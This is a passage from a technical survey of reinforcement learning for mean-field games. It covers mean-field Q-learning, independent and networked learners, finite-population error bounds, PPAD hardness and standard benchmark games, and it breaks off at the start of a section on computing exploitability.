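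The method avoids solving this equation by using the earlier result that the equilibrium average follows the rule z̄ₜ₊₁ = F z̄ₜ with a constant matrix F. In a one-dimensional example, an agent's position halves at every step unless the agent intervenes. The objective penalizes squared distance from the average with weight 0.2 and squared effort with weight 1. The formulas then give H = 0.4, and the equilibrium has F = 0.5. Apart from the constant C, the sum is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.02 + ... = 0.625 times the current average. The learner has to find one number, F, instead of an infinite sequence of averages.

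The algorithm searches for F in an outer loop, so it is one of the methods that freeze the population. For a given F, an actor-critic method learns a best response, and a simulator then computes the new F that this response produces. Under the paper's condition, each round, if computed exactly, multiplies the distance to the equilibrium F by at most a constant below 1, which is 0.84 in the example.

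The guarantee is conservative. If the example starts from F = 0, three exact rounds bring F within 0.01 of its equilibrium value, but the bound requires 28, partly to allow for learning errors. The number of samples the theorem requires is far larger. For one critic update, it is proportional to the fifth power of 1/εᵣ, where the tolerance εᵣ for round r is proportional to ε²/4ʳ and ε is the final error. Halving ε therefore multiplies that number by 1,024, as does each further round, before counting other factors that depend on the policy. The paper contains no experiments that show how many samples the algorithm needs in practice.

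One realistic feature of the analysis is that it lets the agent start anywhere and learn before it has settled into its long-run distribution. Many proofs assume that the data already come from that distribution.

### Learning from one agent's experience

The outer loop still relies on a simulator for the population's response. In 2023, Zaman et al. analysed a learner that has no such outside source of information about the mean field. The game algorithms of Angiuli et al. and Fouque et al. also estimate the population from a single agent's path.

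This only works if the fraction of time the agent spends in each state matches the fraction of the population in that state. Suppose half the population is in each of two states, and the penalty for switching is so large that nobody moves. An estimate based on a single agent's path would then place the whole population in that agent's state, however long the algorithm ran.

Fouque and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition on the transitions. From any two states, the distributions of the next state must overlap by at least α, and the crowd must influence the transitions by less than α. This is a strong requirement. On the seven-position beach, with one move and one random nudge per step, people at opposite ends cannot reach the same position in one step, so their overlap is zero. The linear-quadratic benchmark also fails the condition, because two agents can be so far apart that they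 have practically no chance of landing in the same place. The experiments therefore suggest that the method can work even when the proof's conditions do not hold.

Neither convergence proof gives an upper bound on the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy. Both also assume a simulator that takes the algorithm's own estimate μₙ as input and returns rewards and next states for a population with that distribution. The agent does not need to know the reward and transition functions. In a real population, however, its rewards and next states would depend on the other agents actually present, who may not behave as it did in the past.

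## What happens when every agent learns for itself?

The algorithms described so far train one policy and assume that the whole population follows it. Even the versions that learn from a single agent's path use that agent's history to estimate what everyone else is doing now. In a road network or a swarm of robots, N agents may each learn from their own experience at the same time, with no controller to keep the others' policies fixed. Their policies then differ, if only because they have experienced different random events, and every update changes the environment for the other agents.

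### Replacing the neighbours by their average

An agent that accounts for the others in full needs a Q-function of everybody's actions. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simplify this function in two steps. They first assume that it is an average of pairwise terms, one for each neighbour k:

Qᵢ(x, a₁, ..., a_N) = (1/Nᵢ) Σₖ Qᵢ(x, aᵢ, aₖ)

where Nᵢ is the number of neighbours of agent i. They then replace each neighbour's action by the mean action āᵢ, which lists the share of neighbours choosing each action. If two of four neighbours go left, one stays and one goes right, the mean action is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The first-order errors of this replacement cancel, because deviations from a mean add up to zero, and only second-order terms remain.

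The resulting method, MF-Q, updates its estimate after each step:

Qᵢ(x, aᵢ, āᵢ) ← (1 − ρ) Qᵢ(x, aᵢ, āᵢ) + ρ [rᵢ + γvᵢ(x′)]

Here ρ is the learning rate and vᵢ(x′) is the expected Q-value at the next state under the current policies. An actor-critic version, MF-AC, uses this Q-function as its critic.

In a small example from the paper, nine agents on a 3 × 3 grid choose up or down. The edges wrap around, so each agent has four neighbours, and its reward ranges from −2 if no neighbour makes the same choice to 2 if all four do. Suppose an agent estimates the value of going down at 0.82 when all its neighbours go down. With ρ = 0.1, another step in which it and all its neighbours go down raises the estimate to 0.82 + 0.1 × (2 − 0.82), or about 0.94.

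This estimate remains valid however often the neighbours go down, because their behaviour is now an input. This removes part of the non-stationarity across training. In a game with several steps, some remains because vᵢ(x′) depends on what the neighbours will do next, and that changes when they update their policies.

The agents also choose simultaneously, so no agent knows the mean action in advance. MF-Q starts from the previous mean action, computes each agent's softmax policy, draws actions from these policies to get a new mean, and uses it to recompute the policies. In the two-place game with a large crowd, this is the softmax iteration described earlier, which cycles if the temperature is too low.

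The convergence proof requires policies soft enough for this back-and-forth to settle, but it also assumes that they become greedy in the long run, and these two conditions are in tension. It also requires that, at every stage of training, the equilibrium for the current Q-values is either the best outcome for everyone or a saddle point, where deviations by others never hurt an agent. Yang and colleagues call this a strong constraint and report that learning converged in practice without it.

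### Squeeze, spins and battles

The first experiment, the Gaussian squeeze, has N agents who each pick a whole number from 0 to 9. If the numbers add up to x, the system earns

G(x) = x · exp(−(x − 400)²/200²)

which is highest at a total of about 445. One can think of traffic controllers who each send some vehicles onto a main road that should be full but not jammed. The difficulty depends heavily on N:

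| Agents | Total if everyone picks at random | Average pick at the best total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 450 | 4.4 |
| 500 | 2,250 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 4,500 | 0.4 |

With 100 agents, all the methods did well, as expected, since random picks are already close to optimal. With 500 and 1,000 agents, MF-Q and MF-AC learned a good allocation after a few iterations, while all four baselines failed to learn. The baselines were independent Q-learning, two variants of it that favour actions with a record of good rewards, and an actor-critic method whose critic takes every agent's action as input.

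The experiment does not separate two difficulties. Yang and colleagues credit the mean action with filtering out the noise of so many exploring agents, but a method must also find a detectable reward before it can learn anything, because 500 agents that pick at random earn less than 10⁻³⁰. The mean-field methods trained one critic for all the agents here, so this was not fully independent learning.

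The second experiment uses the Ising model, a physical model of magnetism, with 400 "spins" on a 20 × 20 grid. Each spin is an agent that points up or down and gets a higher reward for pointing the same way as its nearest neighbours. At low temperatures the spins line up, and at high temperatures they point in random directions. MF-Q reproduced a standard physical simulation's curve of alignment against temperature, including the transition at a temperature of about 1.2. The agents had no access to the energy function that physicists use to solve the model.

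The battle game pits two armies of 64 against each other on a grid. An agent earns 5 for a kill and 0.2 for attacking an enemy, and loses 0.1 for being hit. After 2,000 rounds of self-play, the trained armies fought one another for 2,000 more. MF-Q clearly beat independent Q-learning, and the ranking was the same with 8, 144 and 256 agents. But independent Q-learning did far better than MF-AC, so the choice between Q-learning and actor-critic mattered more here than using the mean action. Yang and colleagues suggest that the replay buffer stabilized the Q-learners' training.

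### How this differs from solving a mean-field game

Despite the shared name, MF-Q and mean-field games have different aims. A mean-field equilibrium requires a policy to reproduce the population behaviour it responds to, and MF-Q has no step that checks this. MF-Q also averages the actions of a finite set of neighbours instead of the whole population, and the result can depend on which agents are neighbours, as on the Ising grid. A high winning rate in the battle game shows that an army is strong against particular opponents, but it does not show that the army has low exploitability.

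In the 20-player test described earlier, MF-Q did better than independent learners but worse than the mean-field game method of Guo and colleagues.

MF-Q also requires each agent to know the mean action exactly. An extension by Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues drops this requirement, and its agents keep a probability distribution over possible values of the mean field. The survey *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites this extension and describes Yang and colleagues as the first to combine mean-field theory with multi-agent learning.

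### Learning in rounds

Independent learners can provably reach an equilibrium if they alternate between observing and changing their policies. Yardim, Cayci and colleagues prove this for stationary games in *Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022). Their agents see only their own states, actions and rewards during one long run of the real N-agent system. The method doesn't need a simulator that can rearrange the population. In traffic, rearranging the population would mean forcing thousands of drivers into chosen positions.

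Learning proceeds in rounds:

1. every agent keeps its policy fixed and estimates its action values from its own experience, leaving a gap of several steps between updates so that the population can settle;
2. all agents then change their policies once, at the same moment.

No agent changes its policy during the first step, so the environment becomes stationary for all of them without the need for a controller. The agents must agree beforehand on the number and length of the rounds.

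To update its policy in state x, an agent chooses the action probabilities u that maximise

Σ u(a) q(x, a) + h(u) − (τ/2) Σ (u(a) − π(a | x))²

where q holds the estimated action values and h is a bonus for random behaviour, such as entropy. The last term limits the move away from the current policy π, much as in mirror descent.

If the bonus h is strong enough, the update is a contraction. The paper bounds the contraction factor by (L + τ)/c, where L measures how strongly action values react to a change of policy and c measures the strength of the bonus. This bound is below 1 only if c exceeds L + τ, so smaller steps (a larger τ) cannot replace regularisation in this proof. A suitable bonus also keeps the probability of every action above some minimum, so agents continue to explore without added randomness.

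The bonus cannot shrink to zero, so the familiar bias remains. Yardim and colleagues leave open whether updating a reference policy from time to time, as Isobe and colleagues do for monotone games, could remove it.

#### The cost of diverging policies

The paper also covers a version with a controller, which learns from one agent's experience and gives every agent the same policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this takes on the order of 1/ε² time steps to bring the policy within ε of the equilibrium, apart from an error that depends on N. Fully independent agents need on the order of 1/ε²⁺ᵃ steps, where a ≥ 0 depends on the game and is zero if rewards and transitions are smooth enough.

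Independent learning is less efficient because each agent estimates its action values from different samples, so the agents' policies differ after the first update. But the equilibrium assumes one common policy, and the differences distort every agent's estimates in the next round.

A rough calculation shows how this can change the exponent. Suppose each round halves the distance to equilibrium but doubles the disagreement between agents. Reaching an error of ε takes about log₂(1/ε) rounds, over which the disagreement grows by a factor of 1/ε. The sampling error in each round then has to be about ε² instead of ε. Since sampling error falls with the square root of the number of samples, each round needs about 1/ε⁴ samples instead of 1/ε². Yardim and colleagues note that the worse rate may be an artefact of their analysis.

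Their conditions are also strict. Under any fixed policy, two different populations must move closer together in a single step. The proof derives this from a bound that does not hold for the seven-position beach, for the same reason that the overlap condition of Fouque and colleagues does not hold there.

### When head counts are not enough

Replacing individuals with head counts works only if everyone follows the same policy. *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2022) uses a three-agent example to show how this fails when policies differ.

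Each agent is in state 0, 1 or 2. From state 0, agents move at random to 1 or 2, or occasionally stay. From states 1 and 2, they can choose any state, and there agent 1 always stays put while agent 2 always goes to state 2. Agent 3 is in state 0 and sees one agent in each state. At the next step, the agent in state 1 will stay if it is agent 1 and leave if it is agent 2, but agent 3 sees the same counts in both cases.

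If agent 3 sees the same counts twice in a row, it can work out the answer, because agent 2 would already have left. Past observations therefore help the agent predict the future even when it observes the whole mean field, so it no longer faces a Markov decision process. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that an agent does face a Markov decision process if it observes the mean field and all the others follow the same fixed policy.

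An independent learner ignores this problem and treats its observation as the full state. The researchers cite a ride-hailing method by Li and colleagues, in which each driver learns values from a local view of the city. These values are not a true Q-function, but the method outperformed earlier centralised methods.

### Equilibria of mistaken beliefs

Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, such a learner's estimates still converge if all policies stay fixed and every agent keeps trying every action. The estimates approach the correct values for some Markov decision process, but generally not one that the agent actually faces.

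The researchers define a subjective equilibrium as a set of policies in which each agent estimates that its own policy is at most ε worse than the best one. No agent sees a reason to change, although some might gain by changing. Suppose a crowd alternates between two bars each evening, and a newcomer with no memory cannot see where the crowd is. Each bar is full half the time, so both seem equally good and the newcomer sees no reason to choose differently. Someone who remembered the previous evening could avoid the crowd every time.

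Their learning algorithm has fixed-policy periods, like the method of Yardim and colleagues, but replaces the gradual update with a rule called "win-stay, lose-shift":

1. for a long phase, each agent follows one policy and estimates both the value of that policy and the highest value it could get;
2. if the gap is within its tolerance, the agent keeps the policy;
3. otherwise it draws a new policy at random from a finite list with some probability, and keeps the old one if not.

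The result requires no regularisation or contraction condition. Satisfied agents stay put while the others search. If the agents observe the mean field, some sequence of changes leads from any starting point to a subjective equilibrium. Long enough phases therefore make the probability that the agents are eventually at such an equilibrium as close to 1 as desired. With less information, whether a subjective equilibrium exists is an open question, so the proof assumes that one does. The theorem does not bound the number of phases the search takes.

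The simulation had 20 agents in an epidemic. Each is in bad, medium or good health and can go about its business, wait, or seek treatment. Going out earns 5, treatment costs 3, and each step in bad health costs 10. Agents see their own health and a signal that shows whether at least 35% of the population is in bad health. Yongacoglu and colleagues ran 250 trials, each with 20 phases of 25,000 steps:

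| Phase | Trials in which all 20 agents were satisfied |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 6 | 57.6% |
| 11 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 81.6% |
| 20 | 84.4% |

On average, 19.75 of the 20 agents soon had policies that were good enough by their own estimates. Far fewer followed the policy the researchers had thought sensible, so the population often settled with agents following different policies.

Each agent chose from about 10²² policies, so a blind search could succeed this quickly only because a large share of those policies passed the test. The tolerance ε was 5, as much as an agent earns by going out once, and the algorithm allowed another 1.5 for estimation error. The table also counts only agents that were doing well by their own estimates and does not measure how much they could really have gained.

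### Passing policies to neighbours

Communication can reduce the disagreement that slows independent learning. In *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games* (2023), Patrick Benjamin and Alessandro Abate let agents exchange policies stored as tables. Networked agents considerably outperformed independent ones and often matched a central learner.

Benjamin and Abate (2024), in *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation*, replaced the tables with neural networks. Each agent trains its own Q-network with the Munchausen form of mirror descent, using data that it collected while its policy was fixed. The agents then exchange policies:

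1. each agent adds up its discounted rewards over a number of trial steps, which gives its policy a score σ;
2. it sends the score and its network's weights to its neighbours;
3. it adopts one of the policies it now holds, its own included, choosing policy j with a probability proportional to exp(σⱼ/τ_c);
4. it repeats the exchange for a set number of rounds, passing on whatever policy and score it has adopted.

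The temperature τ_c controls how strongly agents favour high scores. With scores of 10, 11 and 12 and τ_c = 1, the probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%.

Benjamin and Abate prove that networked agents improve faster on average than a central learner, given two assumptions that they call strong: the scores must rank the policies correctly, and the exchange must leave every agent with the same policy. The proof is short because the paper's central learner gives every agent the update of one arbitrary agent, while the networked agents choose by score, which works better than choosing at random. A central learner that compared all the scores, or pooled all the data, would be harder to beat.

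The ranking assumption matters most in games where agents avoid crowds. An agent earns its score while the others follow different policies, but the proof depends on how well a policy does once everyone has adopted it. In the two-place game, the agents at the less crowded place score higher. If everyone copies them, the population cycles as it does under fixed-point iteration.

Most of the tests avoid this danger because they reward agents for acting alike. In one, agents on a 100 × 100 grid are rewarded for gathering anywhere, and in the other, they must agree on one of several targets. Networked agents earned much higher average returns than both independent agents and the central learner. They also converged in well under 100 iterations, while the earlier tabular method took about 200 on a 16 × 16 grid. Benjamin and Abate report that communicating agents also earned more than independent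 ones in a game that does not reward coordination.

Exploitability did not show this advantage. Independent agents had similar or slightly lower exploitability than networked ones, even though the independent agents had hardly learned anything. If everyone is scattered across the grid, one agent gains little by moving, so a population that has failed to gather looks close to equilibrium. The researchers therefore also compared average returns.

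### Estimating the crowd from nearby counts

Policies that depend on the population's distribution create another difficulty for separate agents, who can usually see only part of the population. Benjamin and Abate let each agent make its own estimate of the distribution. The agent counts the agents in the places it can see, combines its counts with those of its neighbours, and assumes the remaining agents are spread evenly over the uncounted places. To do this, it must know the total number of agents.

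Suppose there are 100 people on the seven-position beach, and someone at the bar can see positions 2, 3 and 4, which hold 20, 30 and 20 people. The other 30 must be in the remaining four positions, so the observer estimates 7.5 people at each. A neighbour then reports 15 people at position 5 and 10 at position 6. That leaves five people for positions 0 and 1, so the estimate for each drops to 2.5.

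This version assumes that an agent that can see a position can count every agent there. If agents can see only some of the others at a position, they have to exchange identity labels to avoid counting any agent twice. The uncounted agents could then be anywhere, so the algorithm spreads them over all positions, including those where it has already counted some agents.

### When communication fails

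A central learner is a single point of failure, since no agent receives a new policy if it breaks down. A network degrades more gradually, because an agent that loses all its links keeps its own policy and counts and becomes an independent learner. If the network splits in two, each half can still agree on a policy, but their policies may diverge. Even without a breakdown, a policy can cross only one link per round of exchange, so a large, sparsely connected population may not reach agreement in a few rounds.

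False messages could do more harm than missing ones, because the rule doesn't include a check on whether scores are accurate. If a faulty agent reported a score of 20 to the three agents in the earlier example, each would adopt the faulty agent's policy with probability above 99.9%, however bad that policy was.

A later paper, *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (2025), applies the approach to populations that share a common goal, where agents have no motive to mislead one another. Wibault and colleagues point out another limitation, which is that agents act without memory in both Benjamin and Abate's work and that of Yongacoglu and colleagues.

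## When do the guarantees hold, and for how many agents?

Real populations are finite, so a mean-field equilibrium is useful only if its policy still works for N agents. Suppose all N agents follow that policy, and replace the mean field with the actual share of agents in each state. The policy is an ε-equilibrium of the N-agent game if no single agent can gain more than ε by switching while the others keep to it. Laurière and colleagues explain that, under suitable assumptions, ε goes to zero as N grows. The converse, that the equilibria of the N-agent games approach the mean-field equilibrium, is usually harder to prove.

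These results require identical agents that affect one another only through their distribution. *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games* (2025) sorts non-identical players into groups, which adds error terms for the groups to its exploitability bound.

### Sampling error

A finite population differs from the mean field in two ways. One agent's move changes the population shares by up to 1/N, and the other agents' random outcomes add an error of order 1/√N. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) bounds the N-agent exploitability of a learned policy by its mean-field exploitability plus a term of order 1/√N. Training can reduce only the first term, and having more agents does not make up for a badly trained policy.

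The static beach from the first section, where each person picks the bar with probability 0.35 at equilibrium, shows how large these errors are. The table gives the share of the crowd that would have to move, on average, to match the equilibrium shares exactly, and how much one person could gain by deviating:

| People | Share out of place | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.2% | 0.029 |
| 1,000 | 2.3% | 0.003 |
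| 10,000 | 0.7% | 0.0003 |

The share of people out of place falls as 1/√N, but exploitability falls faster, as 1/N. The crowding penalty is proportional to the number of people at a position, so the effects of unusually large and small crowds cancel out in the expected reward. Only each person's own contribution to the crowd remains, and it makes the bar very slightly better than the other positions.

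This cancellation fails if people mind crowding only above some threshold. Suppose the penalty at the bar is 40 times the excess over 35%. The penalty is zero in the mean-field limit, but it averages about 0.76 over random crowds drawn from 100 people and about 0.076 with 10,000 people. General bounds must cover such rewards, so they fall only as 1/√N. *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (2025) proves a bound of this kind for finite-horizon games.

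*A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games* (2025) tested populations of 20, 100 and 1,000 independent learners in four static games, including a beach bar game. Larger populations ended with lower exploitability, but in most cases took slightly longer to reach it.

### Long horizons

When a game has many time steps, early sampling errors can grow. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, measure this growth with a number L, the largest factor by which one time step can increase the distance between two populations that follow the same policy. They assume only that rewards and transitions are Lipschitz continuous in the mean field, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Apart from constants, the equilibrium policy's exploitability over H steps is then at most

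H²(1 − Lᴴ) / ((1 − L)√N)

or H³/√N if L = 1. At each step, the agents' random moves add a new error of order 1/√N, while the existing error grows by a factor of at most L. After ten steps, the total can be 11 times the error of a single step if L = 1, and 2,047 times if L = 2.

If the transitions do not depend on the population distribution, the distance between two populations that follow the same policy cannot grow, so L is at most 1. Doubling the horizon then requires 64 times as many agents for the same guarantee. With L = 2, each additional step in the horizon requires roughly four times as many agents.

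Yardim and colleagues also prove that exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable. Their example has six states and two actions. Agents start evenly divided between Left and Right, and each action takes them to a separate intermediate state on their own side. The next step enlarges any majority, regardless of the agents' actions. In the proof, this step multiplies the departure from an even split by five, so if a share x of the population is on the right, each agent goes right with probability 1/2 + 5(x − 1/2), cut off at 0 and 1.

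In the mean-field limit the population stays evenly divided forever. A finite population starts with a small random imbalance, typically 0.5 percentage points for 10,000 agents and 0.05 for a million. The table follows the share on the right from there, ignoring further randomness:

| Step | Mean field | 10,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.5% | 50.05% |
| 2 | 50% | 52.5% | 50.25% |
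| 4 | 50% | 62.5% | 51.25% |
| 6 | 50% | 100% | 56.25% |
| 8 | 50% | 100% | 81.25% |
| 10 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

A population a hundred times as large stays divided for only four more steps. In effect, random variation in a finite population acts as common noise, which the mean-field game did not include. The game's unique equilibrium policy chooses both actions equally often, which lowers an agent's return once everyone has gathered on one side. Unless N is at least of order 2ᴴ, exploitability is proportional to H, as is the highest possible return.

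Yardim and colleagues remark that the N-agent game does have a good policy when H is large. It differs from the mean-field solution, and its exploitability per step is at most of order (log N)/H.

Most games are less extreme. In the epidemic game described earlier, if everyone is fully active, an infected share I becomes I + 0.5I(1 − I) − 0.1I at the next step. A small difference in I is therefore multiplied by 1.4 − I. Early in an epidemic, chance differences grow by almost 40% per step, but they shrink once more than 40% of people are infected. A bound based on L = 1.4 at every step would greatly overstate the error.

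For stationary games, the upper bound is of order 1/((1 − γ)³√N), provided two populations following the same policy never move further apart. With γ = 0.99, this is 10⁶/√N. Returns cannot exceed 100, so, ignoring constants, the bound is informative only for more than 100 million agents.

Without that condition, the error can fall much more slowly than 1/√N. Yardim and colleagues construct games in which exploitability is at least of order N^(−log₂(1/γ)). Halving this lower bound takes about 96 times as many agents if γ = 0.9, and about 6 × 10²⁰ times as many if γ = 0.99.

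### Why computing an equilibrium is hard in general

Even when the rules are fully known, finding a mean-field equilibrium can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game. The relevant class of problems is PPAD, which *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) describes as problems whose solutions must exist because of a particular combinatorial principle. In the standard example, the input describes a very large network of one-way paths and gives the start of one path. That path must end somewhere, but following it to the end may take exponentially many steps.

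A problem is PPAD-complete if it is among the hardest in this class, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm solves such problems. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains that finding a Nash equilibrium is not called NP-complete because NP consists of yes-or-no questions, and the answer to whether a game has a Nash equilibrium is always yes.

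Yardim and colleagues prove three hardness results:

- In stationary games, merely finding a population that stays constant under a given policy is PPAD-complete. The difficulty comes from transitions that depend on the crowd, before best responses enter at all.
- In finite-horizon games, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete with only two time steps, even if transitions ignore the crowd. Here the difficulty comes from the rewards, which need not be monotone.
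- Two-step games remain PPAD-complete when rewards are linear in the mean field, if the required accuracy ε is part of the input. This leaves open an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in 1/ε.

The proof for linear rewards encodes a two-player game as a mean-field game. Half the population acts as player 1 and half as player 2. In the first step, each agent picks a strategy and moves to the state that represents it. In the second, it receives the average payoff of that strategy against the other half of the population. An equilibrium of the mean-field game gives an equilibrium of the two-player game.

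The same construction shows why monotonicity helps. Let A and B be the two players' payoff tables, and compare two populations that differ by dᵢ in player 1's strategies and eⱼ in player 2's. The sum in the Lasry–Lions condition is then 2 Σ (Aᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ) dᵢeⱼ. In a zero-sum game, A + B = 0, so the sum is zero and the mean-field game is monotone. These are also the two-player games that linear programming solves in polynomial time.

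### Structure that makes the problem easier

The convergence results for fictitious play and mirror descent combine monotone rewards with transitions that ignore the crowd. These assumptions do different jobs. Crowd-independent transitions keep the required number of agents polynomial in the horizon, while monotone rewards remove the known source of computational hardness:

| Transitions | Rewards | Agents needed as H grows | Computing an equilibrium |
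|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the crowd | Monotone | Polynomial | Convergence proofs exist |
| Ignore the crowd | Any Lipschitz | Polynomial | PPAD-complete |
| Depend on the crowd | Any Lipschitz | Exponential in the worst case | PPAD-complete |

A potential can also help. Magnino and colleagues give a test for whether one exists when the reward splits into an individual part and a crowd part. Roughly, it exists if extra agents at y affect the reward at x exactly as much as extra agents at x affect the reward at y. Exploration of the four rooms passes this test because only the crowd at an agent's own position matters. A population version of rock-paper-scissors fails it, since more rock helps paper while more paper hurts rock. That game is still monotone, although not strictly, because the sum in the monotonicity condition is always zero.

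A game with a potential can still have more than one equilibrium. In the two-place game, the potential is concave, with one peak at the even split. If people enjoy company instead, the potential's sign flips and it has a peak at each end. For concave potentials, Yardim and colleagues cite a result by Matthieu Geist and colleagues showing that accuracy ε can be reached in a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε². The result covers games in which the crowd enters through a discounted average of its distributions over time.

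Hardness results describe the worst case, and typical games may be much easier. In one family of random games from Magnino and colleagues, both transitions and rewards depended on the crowd, so the games fall outside the monotone class. Even with 400 states, fixed-point iteration and fictitious play reached average exploitability below 0.001.

### Few samples, much computation

A learner that does not know the transition function also has to gather data. Huang, He and Krause (2024), in *Model-Based RL for Mean-Field Games is not Statistically Harder...*, study how much data it needs. Their learner knows the rewards and starts with a set M of candidate transition functions that includes the true one. For each sample, it chooses one policy for the whole population and another for a single agent, then observes that agent's trajectory. In a real population, sampling this way would require a controller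 who can set everybody's policy.

Ignoring minor logarithmic factors, the number of trajectories needed to find an ε-equilibrium is at most of order

H⁷(1 + L_r H)² d log³(|M|/δ) / ε²

where L_r measures how sharply rewards react to the crowd, δ is the permitted probability of failure, and d measures how hard the candidates are to tell apart once the mean field is fixed. With finitely many states and actions, d is at most |X| × |A|, which is 21 for the seven-position beach. The result requires Lipschitz continuity but neither contraction nor monotonicity.

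The algorithm works by elimination. In each round, it fixes a policy for the population, so every candidate predicts one particular mean-field flow and becomes an ordinary single-agent model. Data from the single agent then rule out candidates that predict its movements badly. The choice of policy depends on how much the candidates disagree:

1. If some policy makes them disagree widely, the algorithm uses it, and the data eliminate at least half of them.
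2. Otherwise, under every policy more than half of the candidates cluster around a central one. The algorithm constructs a "bridge policy" that is an approximate equilibrium of its own central candidate. If the true model belongs to that cluster, the bridge policy is an approximate equilibrium of the true game as well. If it does not, the data eliminate the whole cluster.

Every round therefore finds an equilibrium or halves the list, so a million candidates require about 20 rounds.

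This works because checking an equilibrium requires only local knowledge. In the grid game where crowds block the way, an agent has to know how fast it could move through the equilibrium crowd, but not through every other possible crowd. But a planner who wants the best outcome for everyone has to compare different crowds, and Huang and colleagues prove that this problem, cooperative mean-field control, can require a number of samples exponential in the number of states.

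The term log |M| can itself be exponential in the number of states if transitions may depend on the distribution in any Lipschitz way. It is manageable if transitions depend only on a simple summary of the distribution, such as the population's average position, or if a model with a moderate number of parameters describes them.

These results do not conflict with PPAD-hardness, because they concern the number of samples needed, not computing time. Yardim and colleagues assume that the rules are fully known, so their problem is hard even though it requires no samples.

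Huang and colleagues state that their algorithm requires exponential computation. One reason is that it searches a grid of policies. In the beach example, there are 66 ways to divide probability among three actions in steps of 10%. This gives about 5 trillion policies for one time step, and for ten time steps the number of policies has 128 digits. Huang and colleagues also offer a heuristic version that considers only the equilibrium policies of the candidate models. It avoids the exponential search but assumes some other method can compute those equilibria.

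### Several equilibria

In the two-bar game of Magnino and colleagues, where two algorithms reached different equilibria, the bars are at positions 2 and 4, and the reward is

r(x, a, μ) = −c₁|a| − c₂ min(|x − 2|, |x − 4|) + αμ(x)

With c₁ = 0.5, c₂ = 15 and α = 60, company matters much more than distance. The two algorithms were online mirror descent and a particle swarm method. The swarm method keeps many candidate policies and moves each towards the best ones found so far, using exploitability as its only measure of quality. Its exploitability in this game was about 0.00001, so a reader could not tell from that number alone that another solution existed. Magnino and colleagues therefore recommend showing the population and policy alongside exploitability.

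They state that when company matters enough, the game has exactly two equilibria, one for each bar, with everybody gathered there. Without random nudges, there are more. If everyone gathers at position 3, between the bars, each person gets 60 − 15 = 45 per step, while someone who walks to a bar alone gets 0. Nobody gains by leaving alone, although everyone would get 60 if they all moved to the same bar. Zero exploitability therefore does not mean the population is doing well.

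Having several equilibria also complicates the step from the mean field to N agents, because the approximation theorems assume that all agents follow the same equilibrium policy. Suppose 60% of agents have learned to go to the left bar and 40% to the right. Each policy is an equilibrium if all agents use it, but in this mixed population agents on the left get 36 per step and agents on the right get 24.

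### What the theorems leave out

The finite-population bounds of Yardim and colleagues apply to policies that depend only on an agent's own state and the time step, when a deviating agent has only the same information. They do not cover master policies, policies with memory, or common noise. A policy that observes the population could correct or amplify random imbalances, so its error may grow differently with the horizon.

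The largest gap is in training deep networks. The N-agent bounds take a policy's mean-field exploitability as given, and the convergence proofs, including the one for DEDA-FP, take the error in each best response as given. No theorem guarantees in advance that DQN, SAC or PPO will make that error small. Huang and colleagues' result allows neural networks as candidate models, but it assumes the algorithm can search all of them, whereas ordinary training adjusts one network's weights step by step.

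Researchers can instead measure exploitability after training, and can compute it exactly if they know the model. Magnino and colleagues did this for PPO and DQN as best-response solvers inside fictitious play on the seven-position beach. Both ended with exploitability similar to that of exact best responses, although they differed during training and in how much runs varied. The researchers call this comparison preliminary, and results from a game whose Q-function fits in a table of 21 numbers are weak evidence about games that need a network.

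## On which problems have the methods been tested, and what were the results?

Researchers have tested most of these methods on a handful of small games, which differ mainly in how the crowd affects an agent:

| Problem | States | How the mean field enters | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach bar | 7 to 100 positions | Reward falls with the share of people at the agent's position | Dividing a crowd between a popular place and its surroundings |
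| Four rooms | Grid of about 11 × 11 | Reward is −log μ(x) | Spreading out through narrow doors |
| Linear-quadratic | Positions on a line | Reward depends on the population average | Accuracy, since some versions have a known solution |
| Epidemic | Susceptible or infected | Risk of infection rises with the infected share | Transitions that depend on the crowd |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 3 | Reward is the share an agent beats minus the share that beats it | Cycling |
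| Predator-prey | Small grid, several populations | Reward rises with the density of prey and falls with that of predators | Populations with conflicting aims |
| Crowded maze | Grid of about 20 × 20 | Moving costs more in crowded cells | Long routes with many precise moves |

Two papers can use the same name for different games. Four rooms is a stationary game in *Bench-MFG*, but in the survey by Laurière and colleagues it lasts 40 steps and all players start in one corner. Exploitability figures from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

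Four rooms has an unusually simple solution because the average reward per step is the population's entropy, −Σ μ(x) log μ(x), which is highest when people are evenly spread. The 11 × 11 version has 104 free cells, so an even spread gives everyone ln 104, or about 4.64, per step. Laurière and colleagues cite a result by Matthieu Geist and colleagues that this game's equilibrium is also the planner's optimum. On the static beach, by contrast, the planner would send fewer people to the bar than go there at equilibrium.

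In the maze, an agent incurs a penalty of μ(x) if it moves and none if it stays. The Lasry–Lions condition requires the reward to split into an individual part and a crowd part, but the maze reward does not, because the crowd's effect depends on the action. The epidemic game does not satisfy the condition either. Good results on these two games are therefore evidence that the methods can work in cases that the usual convergence proofs do not cover.

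### How to compute exploitability

If the rules are known and the state space is small, three passes through the time steps give the exact exploitability of a policy π in a finite-horizon game:

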